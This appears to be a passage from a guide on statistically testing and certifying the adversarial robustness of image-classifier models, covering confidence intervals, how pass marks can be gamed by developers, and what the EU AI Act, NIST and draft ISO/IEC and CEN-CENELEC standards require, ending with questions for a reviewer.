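The 1,000 images are a sample, and another sample would give a slightly different score. If a share p of n images passes, the usual 95% interval is

$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For p = 0.7 and n = 1,000, the margin is 2.8 percentage points, so the interval runs from 67.2% to 72.8%. About 95% of intervals calculated this way contain the score that the same attack would give on the whole population of images.

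The formula doesn't work when the test finds no failures, because it then gives a margin of zero. If the true failure rate is q, the chance of seeing no failures in n images is (1 − q)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when q is about 3/n. A tester who sees no failures in 1,000 images can therefore rule out only failure rates above about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

| Images tested | Margin if 70% pass | Highest plausible failure rate if none fail |
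|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.0 points | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | ±2.8 points | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | ±0.9 points | 0.03% |

At 6,000 parts an hour, a failure rate of 0.3% means an attack could succeed on 18 parts an hour. The supplier with a crate of cracked parts needs only one vulnerable part, and if 0.3% of cracked parts are vulnerable, a crate of 1,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one.

These figures are valid only if the images are independent, which is why the company used one per part. If it had photographed 100 parts ten times each, and all ten photographs of a part passed or failed together, the 1,000 images would carry no more information than 100, and the margin would be 9 points. The figures also apply only to images drawn in the same way as the sample, so a sample taken from line 2 in September provides little evidence about line 5 or a new camera.

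### The error that more data can't reduce

Accuracy under attack differs from robust accuracy for two separate reasons:

measured accuracy = robust accuracy + share of errors the attack missed + sampling error

Testing more images reduces sampling error, which can raise or lower the score. It doesn't reduce the error from adversarial examples the attack fails to find, which can only raise the score. On 100 CIFAR-10 images, AutoAttack's result for the "Ensemble everything everywhere" defence was at least 50 points too high. Running it on 10,000 images would have cut the margin of sampling error from 9.5 points to 1.0 without correcting that overestimate.

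Only the upper end of the company's interval, 67.2% to 72.8%, therefore limits robust accuracy. To get a lower limit, the company needs certificates. If the model is correct and certified on 500 of the same 1,000 images, certified accuracy is 50%, with a margin of 3.1 points. Together, the two tests put robust accuracy between 46.9% and 72.8% at 95% confidence, provided the certificates are valid for the deployed model.

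### How a pass mark changes the result

Suppose the factory will buy only models that score at least 70% in the company's test. A model whose true score under the attack is 68% has about a 9% chance of passing on a random sample of 1,000 images. If the company can try ten fresh samples and submit the best result, the chance rises to about 60%.

The factory can make a lucky pass less likely by requiring the lower end of the interval to reach 70%, which takes 728 correct images out of 1,000. A model with a true score of exactly 70% would then pass about 3% of the time instead of half. This makes the factory more certain of the score under that attack, but not of robust accuracy.

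A pass mark also rewards developers for training on the norm used in the test. Only one of the three CIFAR-10 models compared earlier under several norms would reach a pass mark of 65% at the usual L-infinity budget. That model was trained for L-infinity and was by far the weakest under L1, so it would be the worst choice of the three if the attacker can concentrate changes in a few pixels. A pass mark can also reward training at too large a budget, as with Kang and colleagues' network trained at 16 levels.

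A company can also pass a test by choosing the budget after seeing the results. The smallest LipNeXt network would pass a 70% mark for certified accuracy at an L2 radius of 0.14 and fail it at 0.28. Hu and colleagues published both figures, but a seller could publish only the first. When a paper reports results for a single budget, readers can't tell whether another budget would have changed the verdict, though that isn't evidence that anyone chose the budget to suit the result.

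ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2025), a draft standard on statistical testing, requires developers to set the threshold before the assessment and justify it. But it allows a developer who sets none at the start of a project to define one during development, after measuring the model's baseline performance. The developer could then choose a threshold just below a score the model has already reached, so a reviewer needs to know when and why the developer chose it.

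Official advice can also encourage repeated testing. In a guide to the EU's AI Act, Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), tells providers whose systems fall short to go back a stage. They can then add metrics, rethink the experiments, change how they collect data or correct the analysis, repeating the process until they reach the goal. This is sensible during development, but as a final test it would let the 68% model through. The last round therefore needs fresh images, a fixed procedure and a record of every earlier attempt.

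### Averages and drops

A model can average 70% and still fail on most images of one class. If the 1,000 images are split equally among ten kinds of part, the model could pass on 75% of the images of each of nine kinds and 25% of the images of the tenth. An attacker who can choose the part will choose the tenth kind.

Ehghaghi and colleagues found such differences between categories of harm in language models. Vassilev and colleagues warn that optimizing a system for robustness can make its results less fair. The draft ISO/IEC standard requires developers to test each part of the system's intended range of inputs against a separate threshold.

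Scores on small groups vary by chance, however. With 100 images per class, a model that is equally robust on all ten classes would still, on average, score only about 63% on its worst class. A score of 25% is far too low for chance to explain, but 63% isn't evidence of a weak class. The tester should draw more images of that class before deciding whether it is weak.

The draft standard also describes a pass mark based on how much performance drops between normal and altered conditions, with a smaller drop counting as more robust. Used alone, this measure favours poor models. Suppose half the parts are sound and the factory allows a drop of 15 points.

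| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Drop | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 75% | 20 points | fail |
| B | 60% | 50% | 10 points | pass |
| Always answers "sound" | 50% | 50% | 0 points | pass |

Model A is the most accurate of the three both with and without an attack, yet it is the only one that fails. Setting separate pass marks for ordinary accuracy and accuracy under attack would avoid this. Vassilev and colleagues similarly recommend judging accuracy and robustness together. If one model is more accurate and another more robust, the buyer has to decide which matters more.

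### What standards and law require

NIST's guide and the AI Act set no norm, budget or pass mark for robustness, so someone, usually the developer, has to choose them for each system.

The NIST guide is voluntary. Vassilev and colleagues do not recommend an acceptable level of risk, because that depends on the application. They call results from different papers "routinely incomparable", since the papers use different assumptions and methods. They still recommend testing before deployment, because it can make attacks too difficult for would-be attackers, but they advise organisations with high stakes to consider other safeguards as well.

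For formal proofs, the published ISO/IEC standard requires a statement of the inputs covered, the possible outputs and the stability property expected. One of its examples is a network that must still recognise a car in a picture rotated by up to 5 degrees. The rules for a stability criterion don't specify a norm or a perturbation size. The standard also notes that a guarantee around one test image doesn't extend to another. The draft on statistical testing likewise leaves the threshold to the developer, and it requires tests of meaningful combinations of perturbations.

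NIST's guide notes that in fields such as avionics, where formal verification has a long history, people use it mainly where regulations require it, because it costs so much. If developers can choose, few may therefore pay for proofs.

Article 15 of the AI Act is binding law and requires high-risk systems to achieve, as AESIA quotes it, "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". The European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring that level. Providers must declare accuracy figures in the instructions for use, and Article 13 requires them to include the level of robustness against which they tested the system. When AESIA revised its guide in December 2025, an amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, was still awaiting approval.

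The Act divides the subject differently from most research. Its paragraph on robustness covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, while its paragraph on cybersecurity covers adversarial examples. A norm-ball test is therefore more relevant to the cybersecurity paragraph, and a fog test to the robustness paragraph. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) aims to connect the legal and technical language.

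AESIA leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to the provider. Its example is a system that detects false reports. The tester randomly changes 5% of the words in each report, or ten words in a 200-word report, using a general Spanish word list, and checks how the output responds. But an attacker would pick the ten words that help most. People would also still have to check the labels.

Harmonised standards are supposed to fill in the details. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission reviews each standard and then cites it in the EU's Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a system which follows the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers.

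The most relevant standards are not finished. In December 2025, AESIA expected the draft prEN 18229-2, on accuracy and robustness, to be the main reference. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* now lists that number as a standard on transparency. The project page *AI trustworthiness framework* from DIN, the German standards body, shows a separate part on robustness that began only on 4 August 2026.

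The cybersecurity standard is further along. The European standards bodies sent out a draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for comment in May. It defines an adversarial example as an input with "a small perturbation" that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour, but doesn't specify how small the perturbation must be or in what norm it is measured. The draft defines model evasion more broadly, as altering a system's correct behaviour on particular inputs, with no limit on the size of the change. A provider who tested only small perturbations would therefore leave part of that threat untested. The draft also states that it offers no guarantee against all possible attacks.

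iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, the catalogue entry for this draft, gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date. Vague wording may survive until then. Under CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), a draft that gets a positive response can skip the final vote, and any comments then wait for the next version.

*Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that robustness depends on which aspect of performance must stay stable, which perturbations the system must withstand and where it operates. It finds that the planned EU standards, which aim to cover all sectors, don't yet provide that detail. A single legal budget for all systems would make little sense, since a pixel budget such as 8/255 has no meaning for a loan application. But providers who choose their own test have a reason to choose an easy one. A standard could limit this without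 setting a number by requiring providers to derive the budget from a written threat model and fix it before testing.

### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who receives a test report or certificate can ask the following.

1. What can a real attacker do that the test didn't allow? Ask for the threat model, and for the reasons behind the norm and the budget.
2. Is the tested model the one in use? The weights, number format, preprocessing and any voting or abstention rule should all match.
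3. When did the developer fix the budget and pass mark, and how many tests came before this one? If there is no dated record, treat the result as exploratory.
4. What are the raw counts? Ask how many inputs the tester drew, excluded, and saw the model label correctly with and without the attack.
5. How did the tester draw the inputs, and how many are independent? A thousand frames from one video are not a thousand independent tests.
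6. Did people check that the correct label stays the same within the budget?
7. For an attack, who tried to break this particular model, and did they have a reason to succeed? Vassilev and colleagues want developers to attack their own defences, but an outside team has less to lose by finding a failure. Ask for the altered inputs and rerun them.
8. For a certificate, is the guarantee certain, probable for each input, or only an average? Ask whether the proof allows for rounding, and how many certified answers were wrong.
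9. How does the model perform at half and twice the budget, under a norm that the developer didn't train for, and on its worst class?
10. Which changes will trigger a new test? Retraining, a smaller number format and a new camera should all be on the list.
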